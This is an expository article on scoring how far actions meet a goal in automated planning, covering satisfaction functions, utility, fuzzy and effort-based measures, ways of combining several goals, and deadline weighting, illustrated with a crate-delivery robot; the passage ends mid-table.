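# Graded Goal Satisfaction: Scoring How Far Actions Meet an Objective, and What Counts as an Ideal State

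## From goals that are met or missed to goals met by degrees

Graded goal satisfaction means judging actions by how far they meet an objective, not only by whether they do. A delivery of nine crates out of ten ordered would fail an all-or-nothing goal but mostly meet a graded one. The idea belongs to automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that builds programs to work out a course of action in advance. Much of its mathematics comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and preferences. In both fields, an agent is anything that chooses actions, whether a person, a robot or a program.

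For example, a robot has three trips to deliver 10 crates. It delivers 3 crates on each trip by the long road (L) and 4 on each trip through a garden (G).

A *state* is a complete description of the relevant world at one moment. Here it covers how many trips the robot has made, how many crates it has delivered and what condition the garden is in. An *action sequence*, or action string, is an ordered list of actions, such as LGL for road, garden, road. Two choices on each of three trips make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 sequences. Carrying out a sequence produces a *trajectory*, the whole course of states and actions from start to finish. Haddawy and Hanks call much the same thing a "chronicle" in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners* (1998). The difference between a state and a trajectory matters because LGL and GLL both finish with 10 crates delivered and one garden trip made,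 but get there by different routes.

A *binary goal* divides outcomes into those that meet it and those that do not. *Preferential Semantics for Goals* (Wellman and Doyle, 1991) describes the goals of planning programs this way. The classical planning task follows from such goals, and *Partial Satisfaction Planning* (Benton, 2012) describes it as the search for a sequence of actions that leads from an initial state to some state satisfying all the goals. If the robot's goal is "at least 10 crates delivered", the sequence LLL fails because it delivers only 9. The other seven sequences deliver 10, 11 or 12 crates and succeed.

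### Three limits of all-or-nothing goals

Haddawy and Hanks searched the proceedings of the 1992, 1994 and 1996 AI Planning Systems conferences to see how common binary goals were. In 55 of the 67 papers that reported a planning algorithm and were clear about what counted as success, a plan succeeded if the goal held at the end and failed otherwise.

A binary goal is useful because it is short to state and gives a program something to work backwards from. If the goal is to have crates at the destination, the program can look for actions that put crates there, then for whatever those actions require, and ignore everything else. A bare ranking of complete outcomes doesn't guide the search in this way. In the worst case, as Haddawy and Hanks point out, the program can only generate two finished plans, discard the lower-ranked one and start again. They aimed to keep the goal and its structure,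 but allow plans to meet it by degrees.

They list three limits of the all-or-nothing verdict. One is that only the end of the plan counts, which rules out goals such as keeping a room between 65 and 75 degrees from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. A room that froze at noon but was back in that range by five would pass.

Binary goals also treat a near miss as total failure. Haddawy and Hanks imagine someone who asks for three books from the library and wants the other two even if one is out on loan. If the goal is "all three books", coming home with two counts the same as coming home with none, so a planner has no reason to include the trip once one book is known to be missing. Similarly, if a job is due at noon, finishing at 12:05 may be much better than finishing the next morning, but a strict deadline counts both as failures. The robot that delivers 9 crates by road also scores the same as a robot that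 never sets off.

The remaining limit is that all successful plans count as equal, even if some are wasteful. Haddawy and Hanks give the example of running errands when fuel is expensive. Wellman and Doyle use the hungry monkey of the planning literature, whose goal is to have bananas. Outcomes in which it has bananas differ in how long the monkey took to get them, how good they are and whether it slipped on a peel along the way. Many outcomes with bananas are worse for the monkey than many outcomes without them. If the goal were the whole standard of preference, it would still not be irrational for the monkey to ignore all of these differences.

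Haddawy and Hanks grant that classical planning does not exclude such cases in principle, but they complain that few working algorithms could handle them. They also allow that the simple model may suit an agent that must achieve its goal no matter what. Current theory still uses binary goals. For example, *General agents contain world models* (2025) concerns agents that receive a goal as an input, and defines the optimal agent as the one that maximises the probability of achieving each goal, with no credit for getting close.

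### A score from 0 to 1

A *satisfaction function* assigns each state or trajectory a number from 0 (goal not met at all) to 1 (fully met), called its *degree of satisfaction*. A binary goal is the special case in which the function assigns only 0 or 1.

For the robot, a simple rule is to divide the crates delivered by 10 and cap the result at 1:

degree of satisfaction = min(1, crates delivered / 10)

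| Action sequences | Garden trips | Crates delivered | Binary goal | Degree of satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLL | 0 | 9 | missed | 0.9 |
| LLG, LGL, GLL | 1 | 10 | met | 1 |
| LGG, GLG, GGL | 2 | 11 | met | 1 |
| GGG | 3 | 12 | met | 1 |

The cap reflects how van Riemsdijk and Yorke-Smith (2012) define a goal in *Towards Reasoning with Partial Goal Satisfaction in Intelligent Agents*. They argue that we must define what it means to fully meet a goal before we can define what it means to partly meet it. They call the threshold for fully meeting a goal the completion value, and an agent may overshoot it. In their example, rescuers expect to find six people in a forest, but there are seven. If the last two turn up together, the count goes from five to seven without ever being six. The robot's completion value is 10 crates, so the two extra crates from GGG add nothing to its score.

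Dividing by ten is only one possible rule. Haddawy and Hanks mention a delivery of rocks in which three tons are better than two but anything under two is useless. A straight proportion would wrongly give partial credit for a delivery of one ton.

Grading changes only the top row of the table, where LLL goes from failure to 0.9. This removes the second limit, the one about near misses, but not the others. The score still depends only on the final crate count, and the other seven sequences still tie. Each garden trip does damage that the goal does not mention, so LLG, with one garden trip, and GGG, with three, both get full marks. LLL is the only sequence that avoids the garden, and the only one that gets less than full marks.

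### Satisfaction and utility

A *utility function* also attaches numbers to outcomes, but it does so to represent preferences, including preferences between gambles. The preferences between gambles give the numbers their meaning. If the numbers record only an order from worst to best, any other numbers in the same order would do as well, and their averages can't be used to compare gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example with two even gambles, one with prizes numbered 2 and 4 and the other with prizes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Relabelling the 5 as 10 keeps the prizes in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, so the second gamble then looks better.

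A person's preferences between gambles show how far apart her options are in utility. In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. She is offered a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, with the chances adjusted until she likes it exactly as much as a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok's utility is 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The end points are arbitrary. If Amsterdam were 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would be 4, which is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

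The robot's 0.9 is not yet a utility, because it comes from counting crates, not from asking the customer about gambles. A customer who can do very little with fewer than ten crates might give up a certain nine for even a modest chance of ten, at the risk of getting none. On a scale from 0 for no crates to 1 for ten, nine crates would then have a utility well below 0.9. Another customer might refuse the gamble at almost any odds, and for that customer the utility of nine crates would be higher. Haddawy and Hanks define the degree of satisfaction for a single goal as a utility from 0 to 1, and they describe how to find its values by asking about lotteries. A score that somebody writes down without asking such questions is not guaranteed to be a utility.

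### How far, how likely, how much it matters

People tend to confuse the degree to which an outcome meets a goal with the probability of meeting it and the goal's weight against other goals, partly because all three can range from 0 to 1. Haddawy and Hanks give each its own symbol. For a goal *i*, U<sub>i</sub>(c) is how far trajectory *c* satisfies it, P(c | plan) is the probability that the plan produces *c*, and k<sub>i</sub> is its weight. In the simplest version of their model, the utility of a trajectory is the sum of the weighted satisfactions, plus a similar term for the fuel, time or money used.

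The first two are the easiest to confuse. LLL is certain to deliver nine crates, and scores 0.9. A courier who brings all ten crates nine times out of ten, and none otherwise, also averages 0.9, although no single delivery scores 0.9. The *probability of full attainment*, the chance of scoring 1, is 0.9 for the courier and zero for LLL. With a binary goal, the average score always equals the probability of full attainment, because the average of a string of ones and zeros is the share of ones. People who learned to think about goals in binary terms therefore had little reason to separate the two.

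The overlap persists in recent work. Murphy (2026), in *A note on goal-based hierarchical RL*, describes an agent that learns from reward and cannot see the whole state of the world, so it has to estimate whether it has reached its goal. It uses what Murphy calls a satisfaction model, which gives values between 0 and 1. One way he suggests of training the model is to add up the probabilities the agent assigns to the states inside the goal. A value of 0.9 from a model trained this way means that a yes-or-no goal probably holds, not that the agent has done nine tenths of the job. Chess programs are an older example. Wellman and Doyle note that the right score for a position in the middle of a game is the probability of winning from it, so a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of winning rather than partial progress towards checkmate.

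A goal's weight is also separate from how fully the goal is met. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) treats a goal as a set of requirements paired with a value for achieving them. In its disaster-relief example, running a hospital requires medics, water and medicines and has a value of 25, while a survivor camp requires a secure area and a shelter and has a value of 18. These values can help an agent decide which to attempt when it cannot do both, but they don't measure how good a hospital is if it has medics and water but no medicines. According to van Riemsdijk and Yorke-Smith, researchers usually attach numbers to goals to decide which goals to pursue or which plan to pick.

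### Targets and measures of success

The word "goal" can also refer to either a target state or a measure of success. A target state is a condition of the world that the agent's actions aim at, such as ten crates delivered. A measure of success is a quantity used to rate states as better or worse, such as the number of crates delivered divided by ten, capped at 1. The essay *Two Notions of a Goal*, published on the forum LessWrong, calls these "target states" and "success metrics".

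The states that score highest on a measure form a target, called the *ideal set*. The target alone is not enough to recover the measure. Someone who knows only that the robot should deliver ten crates cannot tell whether delivering nine should score 0.9, 0.5 or 0, because all three scores fit the same target. Whoever grades a goal must therefore always add information that the target did not contain.

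For some goals, it may be hard to score how far an outcome meets them. Ngo (2026), in *On Goal-Models*, contrasts a utility function, which gives a number for any state or trajectory, with the ideal that guides the builder of a great cathedral. The builder has a sense of how the parts should fit together, but may have no meaningful answer to how far a given cathedral falls short, or to what chance of one cathedral would be worth a given chance of another. Similarly, a rocket locked on a target keeps checking whether it is on course and corrects, without calculating how bad a miss would be in each direction. Ngo describes the idea as still half-formed and thinks it works best close to the goal. A high-school student who wants to run a large company is too far away to steer this way, and has to choose between plans by how likely each is to succeed. The robot's choice among eight sequences looks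 more like the student's position than the rocket's, because the robot has to compare finished plans before it sets out and so needs some way of ranking them.

Even a good measure covers only part of what people mean by having a goal. Wellman and Doyle observe that adopting a goal in a planning system expresses a desire and makes a commitment to pursue it, and they set the commitment aside to analyse the desire. A satisfaction function also leaves out the commitment. The 0.9 for LLL rates an outcome, and whether the robot should settle for it or keep looking for another way is a separate decision.

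A measure of success also depends on whose perspective it takes. *Two Notions of a Goal* uses "success metric" to mean success from the agent's own perspective, not that of the person trying to direct it, as its author explained in a reply to a reader. The robot's measure is the capped crate count, and nothing the robot can do scores higher than GGG on that measure. The person who set the task may rate GGG lower after seeing the garden.

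## Scoring a state against one goal or several

The robot's score of 0.9 was easy to work out because the order already contained a number. For other goals, such as securing an area or arriving promptly, somebody first has to find one. Different ways of doing this can rank the same two states differently. With more than one goal, somebody also has to decide how much of one goal makes up for a shortfall in another.

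### Quantities, thresholds and vague words

When progress can be measured, the usual method is to divide the measured amount by its completion value, as with the crates. Van Riemsdijk and Yorke-Smith call the result "% complete". The division is trivial, and most of the difficulty is in choosing what to measure. In their main example, one goal of a police team dealing with a chemical leak is to evacuate a forest. The team could measure the time spent searching, with two hours as complete because it will then be dark, or the number of tracks searched. A team that spent the whole two hours on one track would score 1 on time and much less on tracks.

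*Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith, 2022) deals with this problem for a Mars rover by using two scores, one for the resources the rover has used and one for the effects it has achieved. Resource use measures effort fairly well but progress poorly, because the rover may drain its battery on a plan that fails or while waiting for another robot. Counting actions is no better, because driving to a new site and switching on a light each count as one action.

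Even a sensible quantity can give odd results if the starting point affects the score. Cossentino, Sabatucci and Mylopoulos (2024), in *Reasoning with Partial Satisfaction in Goal Models*, imagine an ambulance that should reach an accident within 15 minutes but gets only to within 100 metres. They score it as (d − 100)/d, where d is its starting distance in metres. An ambulance that started five kilometres away gets 0.98 and one that started 200 metres away gets 0.5, although both end up 100 metres from the accident.

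They describe this as a fuzzy measure. In fuzzy logic, something can partly belong to a set. No exact distance separates "at the scene" from "not at the scene", so the designer draws a curve that gives each distance a degree of membership from 0 to 1, indicating how well the description fits. This suits vague words, but the designer chooses the curve's shape. Two designers could draw different curves for "promptly", and no measurement of the ambulance would show which was right.

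A fuzzy degree is also easy to confuse with other numbers between 0 and 1. For the same ambulance service, Cossentino and colleagues mention a statistical measure, the share of calls reached in time, and a social one, the share of the people concerned who regard the goal as fully satisfied. If an obstacle blocks the last 100 metres, some of them may decide that the ambulance has arrived. A service could reach 95% of its calls in time, get 98% of the way on one of the others, and fully satisfy 60% of the people concerned, but averaging those three figures would be meaningless.

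### Counting sub-goals

No single quantity measures the goal "secure the area", but a planner can split it into parts. In the chemical leak, securing the area means blocking three roads, and the police can block the third road at either of two places. Van Riemsdijk and Yorke-Smith arrange goals like this in a tree. If every part is necessary, the goal's score is by default the average of the parts' scores. If any one part is enough, the goal's score is the highest of the parts' scores. So the third road gets the higher score of its two possible sites, and the whole goal gets the average score of the three roads.

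With two roads blocked, that average is about 0.67. But people can still drive in by the remaining road, which is why headquarters refuses when the commander in the example proposes to leave one road open. Two other measures in the example differ sharply from each other on such a state. One adds 5 points for each completed road block, so two blocks earn 10. The other follows police doctrine and gives 20 points if all the blocks are up and guarded, 10 if all are up but some have no guard, and 0 otherwise, so two blocks earn nothing.

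A simple count also depends on how the list is divided into items. If the barrier and the guard on one road are separate items, that road counts twice as much as each of the others.

Haddawy and Hanks score such goals by listing the possible cases from worst to best, so that exactly one case holds in any state, and giving each case a number. Suppose the goal is to have block B on top of a red block. The score is 0 if B is not on anything, 0.7 if it is on a block of another colour, and 1 if it is on a red block. A red block with nothing on it earns no credit, although a count of sub-goals might give it half. The drawback is that someone has to choose the intermediate scores, such as the 0.7 here.

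### Partial implication

Logicians have tried to define "partly meets the goal" without numbers. In *Partial Implication Semantics for Desirable Propositions*, Zhou and Chen describe Alice, who wants milk and bread. She knows that the shop has bread but not whether it has milk. No plan is certain to achieve the whole goal, so a classical planner would give her nothing to do. They argue that going for the bread is still reasonable, and they define a relation called partial implication to explain why. A statement partially implies a goal if it is "useful" and "harmless" to the goal in any situation.

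The formal definition uses prime implicants. A prime implicant of a statement is a set of basic facts that guarantees the statement, but would no longer do so if any fact were removed. "Milk and bread" has one prime implicant, {milk, bread}, while "milk or bread" has two, {milk} and {bread}. A possible statement P partially implies a goal Q if, for every prime implicant of P, some prime implicant of Q shares at least one fact with it and contradicts none of its facts.

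Applied to Alice, this gives:

- "Milk" partially implies her goal, and so does "milk and tea".
- "Milk or tea" does not, because it might turn out to be tea.
- "Milk but no bread" does not, because the missing bread contradicts part of the goal.

The answer also depends on what Alice believes. If every packet of tea comes with free milk, then "tea" partially implies her goal too.

In *A Logical Study of Partial Entailment*, Zhou and Zhang (2014) distinguish three strengths of the relation. The weak version requires only a shared fact, so "milk but no bread" qualifies. The middle version is the one just described. The strong version also excludes anything irrelevant, so "milk" qualifies but "milk and tea" does not.

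This is useful for deciding what is worth trying, but it doesn't grade finished states. The output is yes or no, so getting one item from a list of ten qualifies just as getting nine does. Zhou and Chen say they are studying a relation, not a degree. A state is also a complete description, so one that falls short of a goal must contradict some part of every way of achieving it. "Milk" leaves open whether Alice has bread, but a complete description of her kitchen settles it. For complete states, the middle version therefore gives the same results as ordinary success and failure, and only the weak version gives any credit for the milk.

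Partial implication isn't transitive either. "Milk" partially implies "milk and bread", and "milk and bread" partially implies "bread", but "milk" does not partially imply "bread". A planner that breaks a goal into pieces, and those into smaller pieces, can't assume that the smallest pieces help achieve the original goal.

### Progress so far and effort remaining

Van Riemsdijk and Yorke-Smith offer a general scheme that fits many of these measures. Each goal has a progress metric, which is an ordered set of values, and a function that gives the value reached in the current state. A second function gives the highest value the agent could still reach with the means it has. The goal is complete when the current value is at least the completion value, and unachievable when the highest reachable value is below the completion value.

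Before the robot sets out, it could reach 12 crates, which is more than the 10 it needs. If somebody locks the garden gate, it could reach only 9, so the goal is unachievable from the start. After two road trips, the robot has delivered 6 crates and could still reach 10 through the garden. In practice, both functions may be estimates. An agent that overestimates what it can still reach will keep working on a hopeless goal, and one that underestimates it will give up too soon. The scheme also leaves the choice of metric to the designer.

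Cossentino and colleagues measure what is left to do instead of what the agent has done. Their metric, *Effort-to-Satisfaction*, takes a goal, the parts already satisfied and an estimate of the effort for each remaining task. An algorithm lists every set of tasks that would complete the goal, and the score is the lowest effort any of these sets requires. A score of zero means the goal is fully satisfied, and higher scores are worse.

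In the paper's worked example, an agent can complete a goal either by doing the same task four times, which it has done once so far, or by making two different conditions hold together at step 1, 2 or 3. One of those conditions will already hold at step 3. The algorithm finds four sets of tasks that would complete the goal: the three remaining repetitions, both conditions at step 1, both at step 2, or the one missing condition at step 3. If every task takes the same effort, the last set requires the least, so the score should be one unit. The paper gives two units, which doesn't fit its own definition.

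Measuring effort is appealing because it puts unlike goals on one scale. The length of a road and the brightness of its street lights have no common unit, but building the road and lighting it both take work. Cossentino and colleagues intend the measure mainly for the people who have to do that work. For example, the manager of an ambulance service cares how many more ambulances it would take to meet the target, whereas someone waiting for an ambulance cares how close it is.

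Their simulation of a forest fire shows a weakness in scoring a state by the effort remaining. An emergency manager can secure a neighbourhood with sirens or road blocks. The sirens start at once, while the road blocks take time to set up, so at first the siren plan requires less remaining effort and looks better. At minute 75 the fire damages some of the sirens, and the remaining effort rises. Both plans fail in this first run because people are still in the forest at the two-hour deadline. The authors accept that the measure can't reveal such risks by itself, since it covers only the effort needed now and doesn't predict later events.

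Progress and remaining effort can rank the same two states in opposite orders. After LLL, the robot has delivered 9 crates and has no trips left. After two road trips, it has delivered 6 crates and has one trip left. The state after LLL is better by share of the order delivered, at 0.9 against 0.6. It is worse by remaining effort, because the robot can no longer deliver the tenth crate, whereas one garden trip from the other state would complete the order. The share is more useful to a customer who needs crates now, and the remaining effort is more useful to a dispatcher deciding whether to let the robot carry on.

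### What the numbers allow

Whether it makes sense to average or multiply these scores depends on what kind of scale they use. On some scales only the order is meaningful, as with finishing positions in a race. On others the differences are meaningful too. In Celsius, the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Ratios are meaningful only on scales where zero means "none", as with weight.

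Van Riemsdijk and Yorke-Smith note that their calculations have different requirements. To check whether a goal is complete, an agent only needs to be able to order the values. To work out how much benefit is still to come, it subtracts the current value from the completion value, so differences on the scale must be meaningful. Calculating "% complete" requires division.

Differences between utilities can be compared, but their ratios can't, because the end points of a utility scale are arbitrary. Ten crates are twice as many as five but may not be worth twice as much to the customer, so ratios of scores are meaningful only if the score is meant to count crates.

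Picking the best state for one goal requires only that the scores rank the states. Averages, weighted sums and expected degrees also require the differences between scores to be meaningful, and products and percentages require a true zero. Taking the lowest score across several goals requires a 0.5 on one goal to be comparable with a 0.5 on another, which a ranking within each goal does not provide.

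### Minimum, product and weighted sum

Suppose the robot has two customers, a school and a clinic, that each want 10 crates. It could leave 9 at the school and 3 at the clinic, or 5 at each. The table also includes a 9–2 split for comparison.

| Crates at school and clinic | Degrees | Minimum | Product | Equal-weight sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 3 | 0.9, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.6 |
| 9 and 2 | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
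| 5 and 5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The even split has the higher minimum, while 9–3 has the higher equal-weight sum and a slightly higher product (0.27 against 0.25). If the clinic loses one more crate, the even split has the higher product, but the uneven split still has the higher sum.

The minimum depends only on the customer who is worse off. Moving the school from 9 crates to 10 would not change the score, which is hard to defend if the extra crate costs nothing. With the sum, any loss to the clinic is acceptable if the school gains enough. The product lies in between. It is zero if either customer gets nothing, but as long as both get something, a large enough gain for one can outweigh a loss for the other.

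Moving the zero point can also change which split has the higher product. Suppose the first two crates are useless to either customer, so that scores run from 0 at two crates to 1 at ten. The 9–3 split then scores 0.875 and 0.125, with a product of about 0.11. The even split scores 0.375 twice, with a product of about 0.14, so it now ranks higher. The equal-weight sum is still higher for the 9–3 split, at 0.5 compared with 0.375.

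For a weighted sum, the weights matter more than where the zero is set. On the original scores, the 9–3 split scores 0.4 higher than the even split at the school and 0.2 lower at the clinic, so the even split wins if the clinic's weight is more than twice the school's.

### When adding is justified

Haddawy and Hanks ask when someone's preferences justify using a sum. Their starting condition is *mutual utility independence*. A goal is utility independent of the others if a person's choices between gambles on it stay the same whatever happens to the others. For example, the customer might prefer a guaranteed 6 crates for the school to an even chance of 10 or none. If the school's crates are utility independent, that preference holds whether the clinic has no crates or all 10. The independence is mutual if it holds for every goal and every group of goals.

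Under this condition the overall utility takes a fixed form. For two goals it comes to

U = k<sub>1</sub>U<sub>1</sub> + k<sub>2</sub>U<sub>2</sub> + (1 − k<sub>1</sub> − k<sub>2</sub>)U<sub>1</sub>U<sub>2</sub>

where U<sub>1</sub> and U<sub>2</sub> are the degrees for the two goals, and k<sub>1</sub> is the utility of fully meeting the first goal and completely missing the second. If k<sub>1</sub> and k<sub>2</sub> add up to 1, the product term disappears and a weighted sum remains. With any number of goals, the additive form is

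U = k<sub>1</sub>U<sub>1</sub> + … + k<sub>n</sub>U<sub>n</sub> + k<sub>r</sub>U<sub>R</sub>

where U<sub>R</sub> is the score for resources. The ratio of two weights shows how much of one goal the agent would give up for more of the other.

The additive form needs a stronger condition than mutual utility independence. Preferences between gambles must depend only on each goal's separate chance of being met, not on the chance that the goals are met together. Haddawy and Hanks illustrate this with wealth and fame, but their example of a truck that must be "fueled and loaded by 7 a.m." shows more clearly how the additive form can fail. In one gamble, the truck is equally likely to have only fuel or only a load. In another, it is equally likely to have both or neither. Fuel and a load each have a one-half chance in both gambles, so a weighted sum rates the gambles equally, even though only the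 second can produce a truck that is ready to leave.

Their solution is to treat "fuelled and loaded" as one goal, with a score of 1 if both hold and 0 otherwise. Parts that interact belong inside a single goal, so the separate goals at the top level don't interact. They present this as a consequence of mutual utility independence in general, although the form with a product term allows slightly more interaction than they suggest. With k<sub>1</sub> and k<sub>2</sub> both at 0.05, a truck with only fuel scores 0.05 and a truck that is fuelled and loaded scores 1. The form fails when fuel alone is worth exactly nothing, because the owner then cares about loading only if the truck has fuel.

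Goals can be utility independent even when they are hard to achieve together. If the only road to the depot is muddy, a truck may be unable to arrive both on time and clean, but the owner may still value punctuality and cleanliness separately. Utility independence also makes planning easier, because a program can work out the best possible score on each goal separately and use the results to discard unpromising plans early. Checking it for every group of goals would take too many questions, so in practice, according to Haddawy and Hanks, analysts ask about a few cases and then check the general pattern.

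### What a list of goals leaves open

A person may have a list of goals without weights. Wellman and Doyle worked out what such a list implies about preferences. They define a condition as a goal if, all else being equal, an outcome with it is always at least as good as one without it. It is a strict goal if the outcome with it is also better in at least one case. Having bananas is therefore a goal for the hungry monkey if bananas never make an outcome worse when nothing else changes.

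Some things that sound like goals fail this test. In one of their examples, a person wants to wear a raincoat when out in the rain and prefers not to wear one otherwise. Neither "wearing a raincoat" nor "not wearing a raincoat" is a goal, because which is better depends on the weather. Staying out of the rain is a goal, and so is having a dog without fleas. The person can turn the raincoat preference into a goal by adding the condition ("if I am out in the rain, I am wearing a raincoat") or by naming the underlying aim, which is to stay dry.

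The definition also shows a risk in counting sub-goals. Wellman and Doyle prove that a combination of conditions can be a goal even if its parts are not, since a part may have bad side effects when it holds alone. Giving half credit for meeting half of the combination may then reward a state that nobody wants.

A list of goals ranks only some pairs of outcomes. One outcome ranks at least as high as another if it meets every goal the other meets and the two don't differ in anything outside the list. If the goals are "supply the school" and "supply the clinic", supplying both is at least as good as supplying one, but the list doesn't rank supplying only the school against supplying only the clinic. The share of unranked pairs grows quickly as goals are added. With ten goals there are 1,024 combinations of goals met and missed, and the list ranks only about 11% of the pairs.

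The requirement that states agree on everything outside the list is even more restrictive. If the robot's only listed goal is to deliver at least 10 crates, LLG meets it and LLL misses it. But they also differ in what happens to the garden, which is not on the list, so the goal doesn't determine which is better. Wellman and Doyle conclude that to fill such gaps, the agent needs to know how strongly it prefers each goal and how the goals interact.

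### Choosing which goals to meet

*Partial satisfaction planning*, the subject of Benton's work of that name, gives each goal a value and each action a cost. The planner searches for the plan with the highest net benefit, which is the total value of the goals it meets minus the total cost of its actions. Each goal is still either met or missed, but the planner may leave some out. This is a case of the additive form, with cost as the resource term, so a pair like fuel and load again has to be entered as one goal with one value.

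The planner can't decide on each goal separately, because goals may share costs. Suppose the school and the clinic are on the same street, supplying each is worth 5, and driving there costs 7 however many stops the robot makes. Supplying only one of them loses 2, but supplying both gains 3.

The result also depends on what counts as one goal. In the original delivery, suppose each of the 10 crates is a separate goal worth 1, and the robot may make fewer than three trips. If a trip costs 1.5, the best plans deliver all 10 crates, for a net benefit of 5.5. If a trip costs 3.5, a third trip is not worth making, and the best plan is two garden trips, which deliver 8 crates for a net benefit of 1. If the whole order is instead a single goal worth 10, then at that trip cost the best plan is to stay at the depot, because delivering 8 crates is worth nothing and three trips would cost 10.5.

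## Scoring a whole sequence of actions

If only the end state counts, we can score a sequence of actions by working out the state it ends in and applying the satisfaction function to that state. The robot's capped crate count works this way.

Any such rule must give equal scores to sequences that end in the same state, such as LLG, LGL and GLL. But a customer who needs crates early would prefer GLL to LLG, because GLL delivers seven crates in the first two trips and LLG delivers only six.

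### Deadlines as weights over time

Haddawy and Hanks separate what a goal asks for from when it asks for it. They score the "what" at each point in time, multiply each score by a weight for that time, and add up the results:

U(c) = k<sub>d</sub>u(a<sub>d</sub>) + … + k<sub>h</sub>u(a<sub>h</sub>)

Here a<sub>i</sub> is what trajectory *c* achieves at time *i*, such as the tons delivered in that hour. The function u turns this amount into a score, and k<sub>i</sub> is the weight of time *i*. The sum starts at *d*, the earliest time at which a delivery has any value, and stops at the horizon *h*, after which a delivery has none. The paper calls *d* the deadline, but notes that this isn't the usual meaning of the word. The weights add up to 1, so a trajectory that achieves the reference best amount at every time scores 1.

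Their example is a delivery of tomatoes to a warehouse, at up to 10 tons an hour. Deliveries count from 8 a.m., and it doesn't matter when they arrive between then and noon. After noon they steadily lose value until midnight. The customer also regards full loads all morning as worth the same as full loads all afternoon and evening. With 8 a.m. as hour 0, the weights are:

- 1/10 for each of hours 0 to 4
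- (17 − i)/156 for each hour *i* from 5 to 16

The five morning weights add up to 1/2. The later numerators run from 12 down to 1 and add up to 78, which gives 78/156, or another 1/2. The total is therefore 1, as it should be. A full load adds 0.1 to the score at 8 a.m., about 0.077 at 1 p.m., and about 0.006 at midnight.

The weights come from questions about gambles. In a longer example, a customer wants four tons within a window of 40 one-minute slots. The questioner asks the customer to compare a certain 0.1 tons in the first slot alone with a gamble that delivers either 0.1 tons in every slot or nothing at all. The customer finds the two equally good when the gamble has a 2/41 chance of success, so 2/41 becomes the first weight. The other weights decrease linearly.

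In this example, a score of 1 stands for 0.1 tons in every slot, so all four tons in the first slot would score about 1.95. Haddawy and Hanks accept values above 1 because the end points of a utility scale are arbitrary. But to read the result as a degree of satisfaction, you would have to divide every score by 1.95.

Adding up value over time also assumes that the value of one delivery doesn't depend on the others. That assumption fails when the warehouse wants a fixed total, such as 100 tons. If it has received 10 tons an hour from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m., another load at 7 p.m. is worthless, but the same load would have been valuable if nothing had arrived before. Haddawy and Hanks avoid this problem by counting only the first 100 tons.

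They treat a goal like keeping a room between 65 and 75 degrees in a similar way. They divide the day into stretches of constant temperature, score each by its temperature and length, and add up the scores. If the score is the share of time within the range, a room that is too cold for two hours out of eight gets 0.75, even if it is warm again by five o'clock.

*Utility-Directed Planning* (Williamson and Hanks, 1994) scores a goal that the agent meets once, such as having a parcel arrive, with a decay function that stays at 1 until the deadline and falls afterwards. A separate number represents how much the goal is worth.

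### A deadline for the delivery robot

Suppose the customer's deadline comes after the robot's second trip, and crates that arrive on the third trip count half:

degree of satisfaction = min(1, (crates on trips 1 and 2 + half the crates on trip 3) / 10)

| Action sequence | Crates on each trip | Crates delivered | Degree with deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGG | 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 1.00 |
| GGL | 4, 4, 3 | 11 | 0.95 |
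| GLG | 4, 3, 4 | 11 | 0.90 |
| LGG | 3, 4, 4 | 11 | 0.90 |
| GLL | 4, 3, 3 | 10 | 0.85 |
| LGL | 3, 4, 3 | 10 | 0.85 |
| LLG | 3, 3, 4 | 10 | 0.80 |
| LLL | 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 0.75 |

GLL and LLG deliver the same ten crates and end in the same state, but GLL scores 0.85 and LLG scores 0.80 because the extra crate from the garden trip arrives on time in GLL and late in LLG.

Seven sequences tied at the maximum score of 1 when there was no deadline. Adding the deadline leaves only GGG with that score, so the sequence that does the most damage to the garden now ranks first.

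The rule used in the table also lets surplus crates make up for lateness. GGG delivers eight crates on time and four late, and the late ones count as two, for a total of ten. A customer with no use for more than ten crates might prefer Haddawy and Hanks's method, which gives no value to crates beyond the tenth. GGG would then score only 0.90, for eight crates on time and two late, and so would GGL.

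### The weakest step

With a weighted sum, a good hour can compensate for a bad one. Bellman and Zadeh (1970), in *Decision-Making in a Fuzzy Environment*, proposed a rule that doesn't allow this. Their paper appeared in the journal *Management Science* (volume 17, issue 4), and NASA issued an edition of Bellman and Zadeh's work as contractor report CR-1594. They were interested in fuzzy goals and constraints, such as "the cost should not be substantially higher than" some amount. Each action meets its constraint to a degree between 0 and 1, and the final state meets the goal to a degree between 0 and 1. The score of the sequence is the lowest of these degrees:

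D = min(C<sub>0</sub>(u<sub>0</sub>), …, C<sub>N−1</sub>(u<sub>N−1</sub>), G(x<sub>N</sub>))

where u<sub>t</sub> is the action at step *t*, C<sub>t</sub> is the constraint on it, and G(x<sub>N</sub>) is the degree to which the final state meets the goal. Kacprzyk (2002), in *Fuzzy Dynamic Programming*, sets out the rule in this form, along with a method for finding the best sequence by working backwards from the end.

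For example, suppose the robot has no deadline but should use little battery power on each trip. A trip by road meets that constraint fully, to degree 1, and a trip through the garden over soft ground meets it to degree 0.95. The goal is the original crate count, so nine crates score 0.9 and ten or more score 1.

The method starts with the last trip and finds the better action for each number of crates the robot might have delivered by then. It then moves back one trip and uses those results in place of the goal.

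| Trip | Crates delivered so far | Score if L next | Score if G next | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | min(1, 0.9) = 0.9 | min(0.95, 1) = 0.95 | G |
| 3 | 7 or 8 | min(1, 1) = 1 | min(0.95, 1) = 0.95 | L |
| 2 | 3 | min(1, 0.95) = 0.95 | min(0.95, 1) = 0.95 | either |
| 2 | 4 | min(1, 1) = 1 | min(0.95, 1) = 0.95 | L |
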